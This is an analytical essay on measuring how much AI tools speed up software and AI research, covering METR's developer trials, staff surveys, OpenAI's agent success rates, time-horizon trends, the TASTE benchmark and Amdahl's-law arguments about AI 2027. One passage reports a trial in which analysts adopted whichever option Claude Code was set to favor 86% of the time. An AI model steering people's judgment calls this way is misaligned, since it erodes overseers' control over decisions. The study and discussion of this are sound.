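METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and less mature. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* in February 2026, with a warning that they are unreliable.

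| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both new estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include zero. The larger problem is that some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

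Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without it and two with it. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a 2.8x speedup. If the developer submits only the first eight, the experiment will show no speedup.

Both kinds of selection therefore lead METR to underestimate speedups, and it treats its estimates as a probable lower bound. METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but these are the developers who use AI most and the tasks where AI helps most. It is harder to tell in which direction other problems bias the estimates. For example, some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and then couldn't say how long the first task had taken.

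The original trial had this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant writes that he held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. He also left out large, open-ended new projects, where he thought AI might have helped more. METR heard of no such worries while recruiting for the original trial, so the effect was probably smaller then. Still, the true slowdown may have been less than 19%.

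METR believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. That seems right, since the estimate for returning developers moved from a clear slowdown to a likely speedup despite a bias toward understating the speedup. The data can't show how large the speedup was.

### Time saved and value gained

As people became unwilling to work without AI, METR looked for methods that didn't require them to, such as studying records of their work with AI. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 transcripts that seven METR technical staff produced in January 2026 using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the parts that succeeded. METR divided this estimate by the time the person spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message.

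The results ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person. The staff member with the highest figure usually ran more than two agents at once, while the others mostly ran one at a time. METR's first trial assigned tasks one by one, so it may have missed some of the benefit of running agents in parallel.

METR calls these figures a soft upper bound on uplift. When METR checked the model's time estimates against 34 human estimates, the model's were usually longer. The transcripts also don't cover work people do without AI. Someone who codes for four hours at 4x speed and spends four hours in meetings does the equivalent of 20 hours' work in eight, an overall speedup of 2.5x.

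A further reason is that cheap work changes what people choose to do. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, distinguish two ways of measuring time savings:

uplift on old tasks = Σt₀x₀ / Σt₁x₀

uplift on new tasks = Σt₀x₁ / Σt₁x₁

Here *t* is the time one task of a given kind takes, *x* is how many such tasks a person does, and each sum runs over all kinds of task. The subscript 0 means before AI and 1 means with AI. If doubling all of a person's work would double its value, the gain in value lies between the two.

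A hypothetical researcher used to run ten experiments a week at four hours each. AI cuts the time for an experiment to 3.2 hours, and the time for an interactive chart of the results from 20 hours to one. She now runs the same ten experiments in 32 hours and makes eight charts in the other eight. The uplift on her old tasks is 40 / 32, or 1.25x. Her new mix of tasks would have taken 200 hours without AI, 40 for the experiments and 160 for the charts, so the uplift on that mix is 200 / 40, or 5x. But she had never thought a chart worth 20 hours, so most of those 160 hours are not a real gain.

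Cunningham and Whitfill call such work "Cadillac tasks", and the transcript method counts it in full. For one METR employee, about 47% of the estimated time was for work the employee wouldn't have done without AI. The same caution applies to Epoch AI's result from using METR's method on the public code of OpenAI's Codex. Epoch AI found that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI.

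Extra code can also be held up in review. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms from 2021 to March 2026 and compared those that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30% and the number of code submissions by 23%. The number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent more code back for changes. The developers in METR's 2025 study also spent time checking and correcting AI-generated code, but at these firms colleagues did some of that work.

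### What staff surveys can establish

Developers' survey answers can be wrong even about whether AI tools speed them up or slow them down. In METR's first trial, developers believed the tools made them 1.25 times as fast, but they were measured at 0.84 times their speed without the tools. Surveys are still cheap to run, and they are often the only public evidence from inside AI companies.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median answer was 3x for speed but 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the wording, as one would expect if people were doing many Cadillac tasks. When asked the same question about different dates, respondents gave 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven people gave at least two answers of 10x or more.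 METR could see the public work of two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain.

Anthropic's staff report similar growth from a higher level. In August 2025, 132 engineers and researchers reported a 50% productivity gain, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. They also said that 27% of their work with Claude wouldn't have been done otherwise. By March 2026, the median answer had reached 4x in a Slack poll of 130 people, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

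The 4x figure is hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that Anthropic had not published the question it asked staff. They may have meant that their current tasks would take four times as long without AI, which is uplift on new tasks. Or they may have meant that AI helped as much as if everyone worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. A 4x gain in this second sense would be far larger, and Redwood Research's rough guess for the gain in that sense is 1.55x.

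Kwa (2026) arrives at a higher figure without relying on what people believe. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding took up a share *β* of a researcher's time before AI, and code output has grown by a factor *M*, a standard economic model gives

uplift = M^β

With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, this is √8, or about 2.8x, even if AI helps only with code. The answer barely changes if code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other than the model assumes. It depends much more on whether a line of code is still as valuable as it was before AI. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for such padding lowers Kwa's estimate to around 2x. He settles on about 2.5x, though others at METR disagree.

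The firms that Chen and Stratton studied suggest a lower estimate. With the same *β*, a 30% increase in code should have raised their output by 14%, slightly above the upper limit of 12% in the data. Anthropic's researchers may well be better than an average software firm at turning code into results, but with eight times as much code, they also have much more to review.

Developers' estimates of their own speedup were about 1.5 times too high in 2025. Correcting the surveys for that error would reduce a reported 2x to 1.3x and a reported 4x to 2.7x. The correction is uncertain, because METR knows of only one study that has compared beliefs with measurements on the same people, and the error could easily have grown or shrunk since.

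Developers seem to know roughly where AI helps most, even when they misjudge how much it helps. In the first trial, AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had expected it to save at least a third of the time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the follow-up data, with a speedup of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially and 6% overall. Self-reports are therefore more useful for comparisons than for measuring the size of the speedup, and if developers report larger speedups over time in response to the same question, that is some evidence of real improvement.

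Developers also turned down paid work rather than do half of it without AI. This is evidence that AI saves them time, but it isn't proof, because they may want to keep a tool for other reasons. In the original group, 69% kept using Cursor after a trial in which AI had slowed them down, and some found working with it less tiring.

### From maintaining software to AI research

The 2025 trial showed that a model could do well on benchmarks and still fail to speed up experts on code they knew. This counts against the argument from olympiad mathematics, which infers the pace of research from test scores. The trial also showed that an AI company can't rely on its programmers' impressions to tell whether its research is accelerating.

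But the trial did not measure AI research. The developers did not have to choose experiments, wait for training runs or interpret unexpected results, and no task was meant to take longer than two hours. The most similar work at an AI company is probably on the large shared codebase that trains its models, which staff know well and where mistakes have serious consequences. Researchers also write many small programs from scratch and use unfamiliar code. Becker and colleagues note that their results are consistent with large speedups on that kind of work, so AI could have been helping researchers even in early 2025. The trial also did not test agents that work alone for hours, which *AI 2027* expects to produce most of the acceleration.

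METR's later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), used a task closer to research. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

Nobody had to work without AI, so the design avoids the refusals that spoiled the follow-up. But it also measures only the gain from one model to the next, not the total uplift, which could be much larger than 1.8x if Opus 4.6 already helped a lot. The task also had an exact score, the script's running time, which makes it similar to the kernel optimization that AlphaEvolve could already do by automated search.

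## Research judgment and the parts of AI research that are hard to check

A researcher who changes a script to make it faster can time it and find out within minutes whether the change worked. Most decisions in an AI research project can't be measured this way, and a team may never find out whether some of them were right. An AI system that took over the whole project would have to make those decisions too.

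### One project from question to full-scale run

Suppose a team suspects that its training text contains too many near-duplicate documents and that removing them would produce a better model. The project has six stages, and the feedback is very different at each.

| Stage | What the team does | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Picks duplicate text over five other ideas | Arrives months later, and only for the idea it picked |
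| Designing an experiment | Plans to train two small models, one on the original text and one on the filtered text | Colleagues comment within a day, but a flaw may stay hidden |
| Writing code | Writes a filter that finds near-copies | Tests take minutes, but catch only the mistakes someone thought of |
| Running and monitoring | Trains both models and deals with crashes | Continuous and mostly clear |
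| Reading the result | Decides whether the filter really helped | Repeat runs take days and may settle little |
| Deciding what to scale up | Uses the filter for the next large model, or doesn't | Takes weeks or months and covers only the option it chose |

Designing the experiment already requires judgment. If the filter cuts 10 billion tokens of text to 8 billion, the team can train each model on its text once, but then the model trained on filtered text gets a fifth less training. Or the team can train both on 10 billion tokens, but then a quarter of the filtered text is used twice. The two designs answer different questions, and the team can't test which question matters more for its next large model.

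Code that removes near-copies from training data can pass its tests and still be wrong. Many computer programs begin with the same long licence notice, so a careless filter might treat them as duplicates and delete thousands of useful ones. Tests on ordinary articles would not catch this. Monitoring the training run is easier, because the training software logs the model's prediction error every few steps. A crash or a sudden jump in the error is obvious, and the team knows the usual remedies.

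Suppose the filtered model then scores 61.0% on a set of tests and the original 60.2%. Two runs on identical text can differ by that much by chance. Some test questions may have been among the duplicates. If so, the original model had partly memorized the answers, and the filter helped more than the difference in scores shows. Or the missing programs may have made the filtered model worse at coding, which can't be seen in the average. The team can check each possibility, but only after someone has thought of it.

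### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on which of these stages agents do. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that he expected the company to have an automated research intern by September 2026, according to The Information. OpenAI announced that it had reached this goal in *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September. It defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

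The definition leaves the first stage to people, because someone else has to define the task. It also sets no minimum success rate, so a system that often fails at multi-day tasks could still qualify. In a more practical comparison, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that for most tasks he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human research intern.

OpenAI's researchers use agents a lot. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth by usage more than $7,000. Across the research organization, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labor. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the heaviest users' bills at up to $23,000 a day. This spending suggests that OpenAI finds agents useful, but it doesn't show which parts of research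 they can do.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's classification of AI research work, which has six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Choosing a question and deciding what to scale up both belong to "decide". In January 2026 most of the output was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the output.

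That fraction makes planning look rarer than it is, because OpenAI measured output in tokens. Deciding to study duplicate text takes one sentence, while writing the filter takes thousands of tokens of code. Even if an agent made every decision in the project, planning would be a small part of its output. OpenAI provides better evidence by stating directly that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale a system up.

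People can formally make these decisions and still leave much of the judgment to an agent. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis. Some choices had more than one reasonable answer, and the researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favor. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if there were two options and the agent had no influence. Because the assignment was random, the analysts can't simply have been recognizing good advice.

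An AI company could therefore hand over research judgment to an agent without deciding to, and before anyone has shown that the agent's judgment is good. However, the analysts were working on someone else's analysis, and a researcher who has worked on a project for months may defer less to the agent.

The clearest benefit OpenAI describes is in troubleshooting. Several of its teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. The number of experiments per researcher also rose, reaching a record in August, although the company's computing power had grown too. The extra experiments also produce more results for people to interpret.

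### Success by length and by kind of work

A second report followed on November 18, also called OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) but subtitled "The jagged frontier". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents complete research tasks without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
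|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Applying METR's time-horizon curve to these rates gives a rough 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. This treats each band as a single length near its middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours). Neither horizon is precise, because the calculation uses only two numbers for each month and the March figure lies well outside the range that OpenAI measured.

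Even so, these horizons are much shorter than the ones METR measures. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the two at an 80% success rate. He estimates METR-style horizons for the same models from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. These estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI finds in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* are 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or METR's trend predicts.

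Part of this gap arises because METR's horizons use the times of newcomers, who can take up to 18 times as long as people who know the code. If OpenAI's estimates are closer to what its own staff would need, this difference alone could explain much of a 33-fold gap. OpenAI's figures also count only work that an agent finished without help, while real requests are often vague enough to need a follow-up. Naam is right that a METR horizon is not the length of task a company can delegate, but his comparison is weaker evidence that METR is wrong about the long-run trend.

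OpenAI's September report used an "agentic classifier", an automated judge, to decide whether each task had succeeded. Its success estimates cover only tasks whose outcomes OpenAI could determine, and leave out uncertain cases. They would include a filter that works or fails, but might exclude advice on whether to scale the filter up, because nobody knows how the other choice would have turned out. The rates therefore describe the more checkable part of research, and success across all research work is probably lower. In the six months before the report, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours also needed at least one human intervention beyond setting the task.

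OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more long and high-level tasks, so the October tasks in each band may have been harder than the March ones, and the agents may have improved more than the success rates suggest. But researchers also learn what agents can do, which can raise the success rate even if the agents don't improve. Suppose an agent always succeeds at 40 of 100 tasks and always fails at the other 60. If a researcher delegates all 100, the success rate is 40%. If the researcher learns to hold back 30 of the tasks the agent fails, the same agent succeeds at 40 of 70, or 57%. GPT-5 often showed this all-or-nothing pattern on METR's tasks, so the effect could be large.

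Success rates vary even more by kind of work than by task length. EconoTimes reports 79% success for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

Monitoring and writing serving code are both fairly checkable. An engineer can measure whether serving code gives the right output and how fast it runs. A more likely difference than checkability is that monitoring offers constant feedback and a few standard responses, while serving code has to fit into a large system whose requirements are partly unwritten. The open-source developers in METR's 2025 trial described the same difficulty. A quick check makes it easier to train an agent for a task, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will be good at it.

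### METR's longer tasks

METR's earlier suite had too few long tasks to measure the newest models reliably. In an update released on November 20, 2026, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months (interval 2.1 to 4.9). Going from a working week to a working month takes two doublings, which would take about seven months at the central rate and four or ten months at the ends of the interval.

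The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the horizons without treating the human completion times as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

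ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias in the trend. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those people finished faster than an average professional would have. This would make the hardest tasks look shorter than they are and AI progress look slower than it is.

### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

METR also tried tasks that need judgment and have no automatic check. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers then scored. Designing evaluations is part of AI research. An evaluation can run without errors and still measure nothing useful, so the designer has to choose a skill worth measuring, foresee how a model might score well without having that skill, and keep the cost reasonable.

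Press accounts of the result conflict. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review story, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar. But METR itself rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

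METR's wording contradicts Faisal's version but is compatible with the finding that no design was useful. A design can meet a minimum standard of competence and still give METR no reason to use it, for instance because it resembles an existing test. Most likely, after a year of clear improvement, the best models now design evaluations that roughly meet METR's minimum standard but are not good enough to contribute to its work.

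The other judgment task was scoring philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than humans. The task is relevant to AI research because interpreting an experiment often means deciding which of several plausible explanations is sound before anyone has run the next experiment. Philosophy offers many arguments that no experiment can settle. METR (2026) had already used a similar test in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. It had ten business days of access and chose five tasks to judge how far the model might accelerate AI research at Anthropic, including a dataset of rated conceptual arguments.

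If people's ratings define the right answers on such a test, the score partly measures agreement with those people. A model with better judgment than theirs would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. This is unlikely to explain the current shortfall, but it will make the test harder to interpret as models improve.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist cited by Newsroom America, welcomed METR's move toward more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Two days earlier, OpenAI had similarly found that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

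### An attempt to measure research taste

Research taste, or skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results, is hard to measure as a whole. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a benchmark for one part of it. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one, and its answer is correct if it matches the choice of experienced safety researchers.

They built it in three stages:

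1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals.
2. Safety researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, commented on it and reported how confident they were. They then talked through their disagreements and could revise their scores.
3. Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs on which agreement was likely to be high, using labels that researchers had given with "strong" confidence.

This left 92 pairs. A human researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. On 92 pairs, 60% is about 55 right answers, and tossing a coin would give 46 on average. Coin tosses would do at least as well as Fable 5 about 4% of the time, so the model probably has some skill at this, but not much. The same model had been a large help on METR's research task, which could be scored exactly.

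Even after the discussion and the filtering, researchers would disagree with the benchmark on almost a quarter of the pairs. Agreement was presumably lower on the pairs that Baig and colleagues discarded. If experienced people agree this little about which proposals are good, a developer can't get a reliable training signal just by hiring more of them to grade a model's choices.

Nobody carried out the proposals, so TASTE measures whether a model shares researchers' preferences, not whether it can pick the project that will succeed. A model would lose a point for preferring a good idea that most of the field underrates. One AI model wrote all the proposals, so the benchmark may contain few excellent ideas, and recognizing an excellent idea may take a different skill from ranking two ordinary ones. TASTE shows that Fable 5 judges proposals differently from experienced researchers, but it can't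 show how much worse Fable 5's research would be as a result.

### How much of research taste a test can capture

A test with known answers could avoid relying on opinion for at least some of the judgments that make up research taste, such as predicting which ideas will work. In the duplicate-text project, the team had six ideas and had to guess which would help most. A developer could run ten such ideas on small models, record the results, and then ask an AI to choose the three it would try. A random choice of three would include the best idea 30% of the time. The developer would need to do the ten runs only once and could then score any number of models against the results.

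METR's evaluation of Opus 5.5 included a partial test of research judgment, a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun, which is a popular competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Because the agent can't try everything, it has to choose among its ideas. However, the final score also depends on coding skill, so a strong programmer might beat an agent with better judgment. Having agents choose from a fixed list of completed experiments would test judgment separately from coding, but it would leave out ideas that only the agent would have thought of.

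A test could also measure part of a model's ability to interpret results. The developer could plant a known flaw in an experiment, such as the filter that deletes programs with the same licence notice, and ask the model why the coding score fell. Each case has a right answer, and the developer can produce thousands automatically. But a model trained this way might learn to find only the kinds of flaw that developers think of planting. It might also learn to report a flaw in every experiment, so the developer would have to include many sound experiments.

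A test like this can't show which results are worth having. Whether a company should work on duplicate text, or instead on making its models more honest or cheaper to run, depends on what the company wants and what will matter in two years. A list of known experiments also can't include questions nobody has asked yet, and some of the most valuable research starts with those.

Judgment that is hard to check matters less in some kinds of AI research than in others. A team trying to lower the cost of training already knows what it wants, and most of the taste it needs is skill at predicting what will work. Baig and colleagues point out that much of AI safety research instead involves forecasting the risks of systems that don't exist yet, or telling whether a model is deceptive, which requires knowing what it believes and intends. If developers can train taste only where results are measurable,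 they may automate research on making models more capable before they automate research on making them safe. Baig and colleagues built TASTE partly because of this danger.

### Whether judgment improves with general capability

There is a good case that judgment is a separate skill that developers would have to train directly. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that can be checked quickly, and full-scale research decisions provide very few of them. The results also fit this view. Models that can finish a week of checkable work still fail to design an evaluation that METR wants to use, and Fable 5 does only a little better than chance on TASTE. Human careers suggest the same, since plenty of people who excelled in contests never became good at choosing research problems.

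The opposing case is that judgment consists mostly of abilities that improve as models become more capable in general. A researcher may reject a proposal because she remembers a similar one that failed, notices that the control group is wrong, or works out that the effect would be too small to detect. Each takes knowledge or careful reasoning, and better models have more of both. Benchmark scores from very different fields also rise together, and the move from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year suggests that evaluation design may be improving with them. On this view, models still lag in judgment because it takes more capability than they have so far, and they need no special training to catch up.

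A year of improvement in judgment fits both cases, because developers may have trained their newer models directly on judgment tasks. Anthropic builds benchmarks of research judgment, and outsiders can't tell what else it uses them for. The evidence counts against the extreme version of the separate-skill view, which holds that judgment stays the same while everything else improves. But two ratings a year apart are far too few to predict how fast judgment will improve.

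Testing a series of models from the same developer on something like TASTE could show whether their scores rise with their general capability. Ninety-two pairs are too few for this, because the margin of error on a score of 60% is about ten points in either direction, which could hide a real improvement of five points. Detecting that improvement reliably would take several hundred pairs, and experienced researchers would have to read, score and discuss the proposals in each. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

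## Whether uneven abilities slow or speed the automation of research

Models that can finish a week of checkable work still pick the better of two research proposals only slightly more often than chance. This gap could keep people in charge of AI research for years, or a company's very capable coding agents could help close it. The question matters to the argument from olympiad mathematics because the argument's last premise is that the work AI can't yet do does not hold back the automation of research as a whole.

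### What counts as a jagged profile

A jagged capability profile is a pattern of ability far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that people find no harder. AIs do worse on month-long projects than on ten-minute ones, but that alone doesn't make their profile jagged, because people also do worse on longer projects.

Jaggedness is not the same as low average ability, or as unreliability on a single task. Suppose four research tasks each take a skilled person half a day, and that person succeeds at each of them 70% of the time. Here are invented success rates for three AIs, in percent:

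| AI | Speed up a program | Monitor a training run | Write serving code | Choose an experiment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagged | 100 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Unreliable | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Weak | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The jagged and unreliable AIs have the same average, but a company would use them differently. If it can check results, it can run the unreliable AI three times on each task, and at least one attempt will succeed 94% of the time if the attempts are independent. Rerunning the jagged AI will never produce a good choice of experiment, so the company can give that task to a person and trust the AI completely with the first two.

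Real models are both jagged and unreliable. On METR's tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 was more jagged than unreliable, since it always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of them.

A model can be strong at some parts of a job and weak at others. In *When Decades Become Days*, a post on his blog Second Thoughts, Steve Newman writes that models had long since beaten the average radiologist at a range of image-analysis tasks but were not ready to do a radiologist's job. AI research also involves many tasks, and an olympiad gold medal shows a model's strength in one area but gives almost no information about its weaknesses.

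### Amdahl's law

The case for delay rests on Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to describe the limits of parallel computing. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

The term 1 − *f* is the share of the work still done at human speed. As *s* grows, *f*/*s* shrinks toward zero, and the speedup approaches 1 / (1 − *f*).

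If coding takes half the time in AI research, making it infinitely fast only doubles the pace, because the other half takes as long as before (1 / 0.5 = 2). Making coding ten times faster already achieves most of that gain, with a speedup of 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8x.

For a 25-fold multiplier, 1 − *f* can be at most 1/25, so the multiplier is impossible while more than 4% of the work stays at human speed. Even 4% is enough only if the other 96% takes no time at all. If that part runs 100 times faster, the limit falls to about 3%. *AI 2027*'s forecasts include two milestones beyond the superhuman AI researcher, with still higher multipliers:

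| Milestone | Multiplier | Most work that can stay at human speed | In a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5x | 20% | 8 hours |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25x | 4% | 96 minutes |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250x | 0.4% | 10 minutes |
| Superintelligence | 2,000x | 0.05% | 72 seconds |

One long meeting a week to agree on the next experiment would use up the whole allowance for a 25x multiplier.

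### Newman's objection and the reply

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (Newman, 2025) applied Amdahl's law to the *AI 2027* scenario in the month the scenario came out. By the forecast's own estimates, people with no AI help and no added computing power would take about 3.4 years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher, 19 more to reach an AI vastly better than any human researcher, and another 95 to reach superintelligence. The scenario fits these 117 years into nine months of 2027. Newman argued that this is possible only if AI speeds up nearly every detail of the work.

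He gave an example in the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload. AI becomes vastly superhuman at 150 of them and moderately superhuman at 40, but gives little help with the other 10. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can be at most 100 times faster, however good the AI is at everything else.

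Kokotajlo and his colleagues had anticipated the objection with the example of an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but worse than people at implementing them. If each experiment it chooses is worth four times as much, progress is four times faster even if researchers save no time. Amdahl's law seems to limit the gain to 2x if implementation takes half of researchers' time and doesn't speed up, but the law describes how long a fixed list of work takes, and this AI puts better experiments on the list.

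That is correct, but Newman pointed out that progress in AI isn't simply the product of two factors, and that AIs would probably learn to implement experiments well before they learned to choose them. Evidence since then supports the order he predicted. Agents now write much of the code at AI companies, while people still set the priorities.

A reply from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, changed Newman's mind. Greenblatt argued that each milestone in *AI 2027* is defined by an AI's weakest relevant skill. A superhuman AI researcher has to beat people at every task that would otherwise hold research back, so by definition no such task remains. It also works 30 times as fast as a person, so even if it were only as good as people at Newman's last 10 activities, the limit in his example would rise from 100x to 3,000x. Kokotajlo agreed that the forecast already took these bottlenecks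 into account, but said he and his colleagues were very uncertain.

Newman had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, and had assumed that much of the work of building a model fell outside that role. In his follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, but noted that broader milestones might take longer to reach.

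His second point matters more for forecasting, because jaggedness still causes a delay, but before the superhuman researcher arrives. If the weakest skill determines when that happens, excellent coding and mathematics don't bring the date much closer, except by speeding up work on that skill. Greenblatt's reply also depends on the 2025 definition. An AI with a weak skill could meet the AI Futures Project's newer definition, and the weakness could then slow all later progress.

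### The case for speed

An AI with uneven abilities can be useful long before an equally capable AI with even ones. An AI that is slightly worse than a good researcher at everything gives a company of good researchers little reason to change how it works. But one that codes 100 times faster than they do, and can do nothing else, nearly doubles the pace of research if coding is half the work. The company can then use the extra pace to work on what the AI can't do.

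Kokotajlo and Lifland expected that people without AI help would need four years to get from the AI coder to the AI researcher. If research goes twice as fast, that becomes two years, and at five times the pace it becomes less than ten months. How long a weak spot delays automation therefore depends on how much research speeds up before anyone fixes it.

The case that jaggedness speeds up automation has four steps:

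1. AI is strongest at coding and mathematics, which AI research uses heavily.
2. AI companies can reorganize their work around those strengths.
3. They can aim training at the remaining weak spots.
4. They can therefore automate AI research before most other jobs.

The first step holds for much of the work but not for the most senior part. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop with researchers, policy experts and forecasters. It distinguishes the tasks of research engineers, such as implementing experiments, fixing bugs and building training environments, from those of research scientists, such as forming hypotheses, interpreting unexpected results and dividing up computing power. AI was most useful for the engineers' tasks. Coding also matters more than mathematics in this work, because few decisions in an ordinary AI project depend on a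 proof.

Toner and colleagues divide AI research into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. They warn that there may be little sign of progress at the top levels until shortly before full automation. Fast progress in coding is therefore weak evidence about how soon the top levels will be automated.

The second step has good support. Staff at AI companies know their models well, so they can pick tasks that suit the models, and the companies develop and test new models partly on their own research. One successful researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks, AI did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. But reorganizing work this way moves people toward the tasks AI can't do, and speeds up research only until those tasks take up all their time. To speed it up further, a company must use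 what AI does well in place of what it does badly.

### Replacing judgment with experiments

If AI agents can write code for almost nothing, they can make up for some lack of research taste by running more experiments. Suppose one experiment in three succeeds when an experienced researcher chooses, and one in six when an agent does. The agent can match the researcher's results by running twice as many experiments, and the added expense is mainly computing power.

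Running many experiments works well for questions that can be tested on a small model in an hour, but no company can afford many full-scale training runs that take months. The approach also requires a way to tell which experiments succeeded, because an agent that misreads its results will collect false successes faster when it runs more experiments.

The main question is then whether companies run out of computing power for experiments. One commenter asked Newman to imagine an AI company with OpenAI's chips but only 300 researchers of average skill who work 100 times more slowly. It would surely make much slower progress than OpenAI. The commenter argued that if worse and slower researchers can hold a company back that much, better and faster ones should be able to speed it up a lot.

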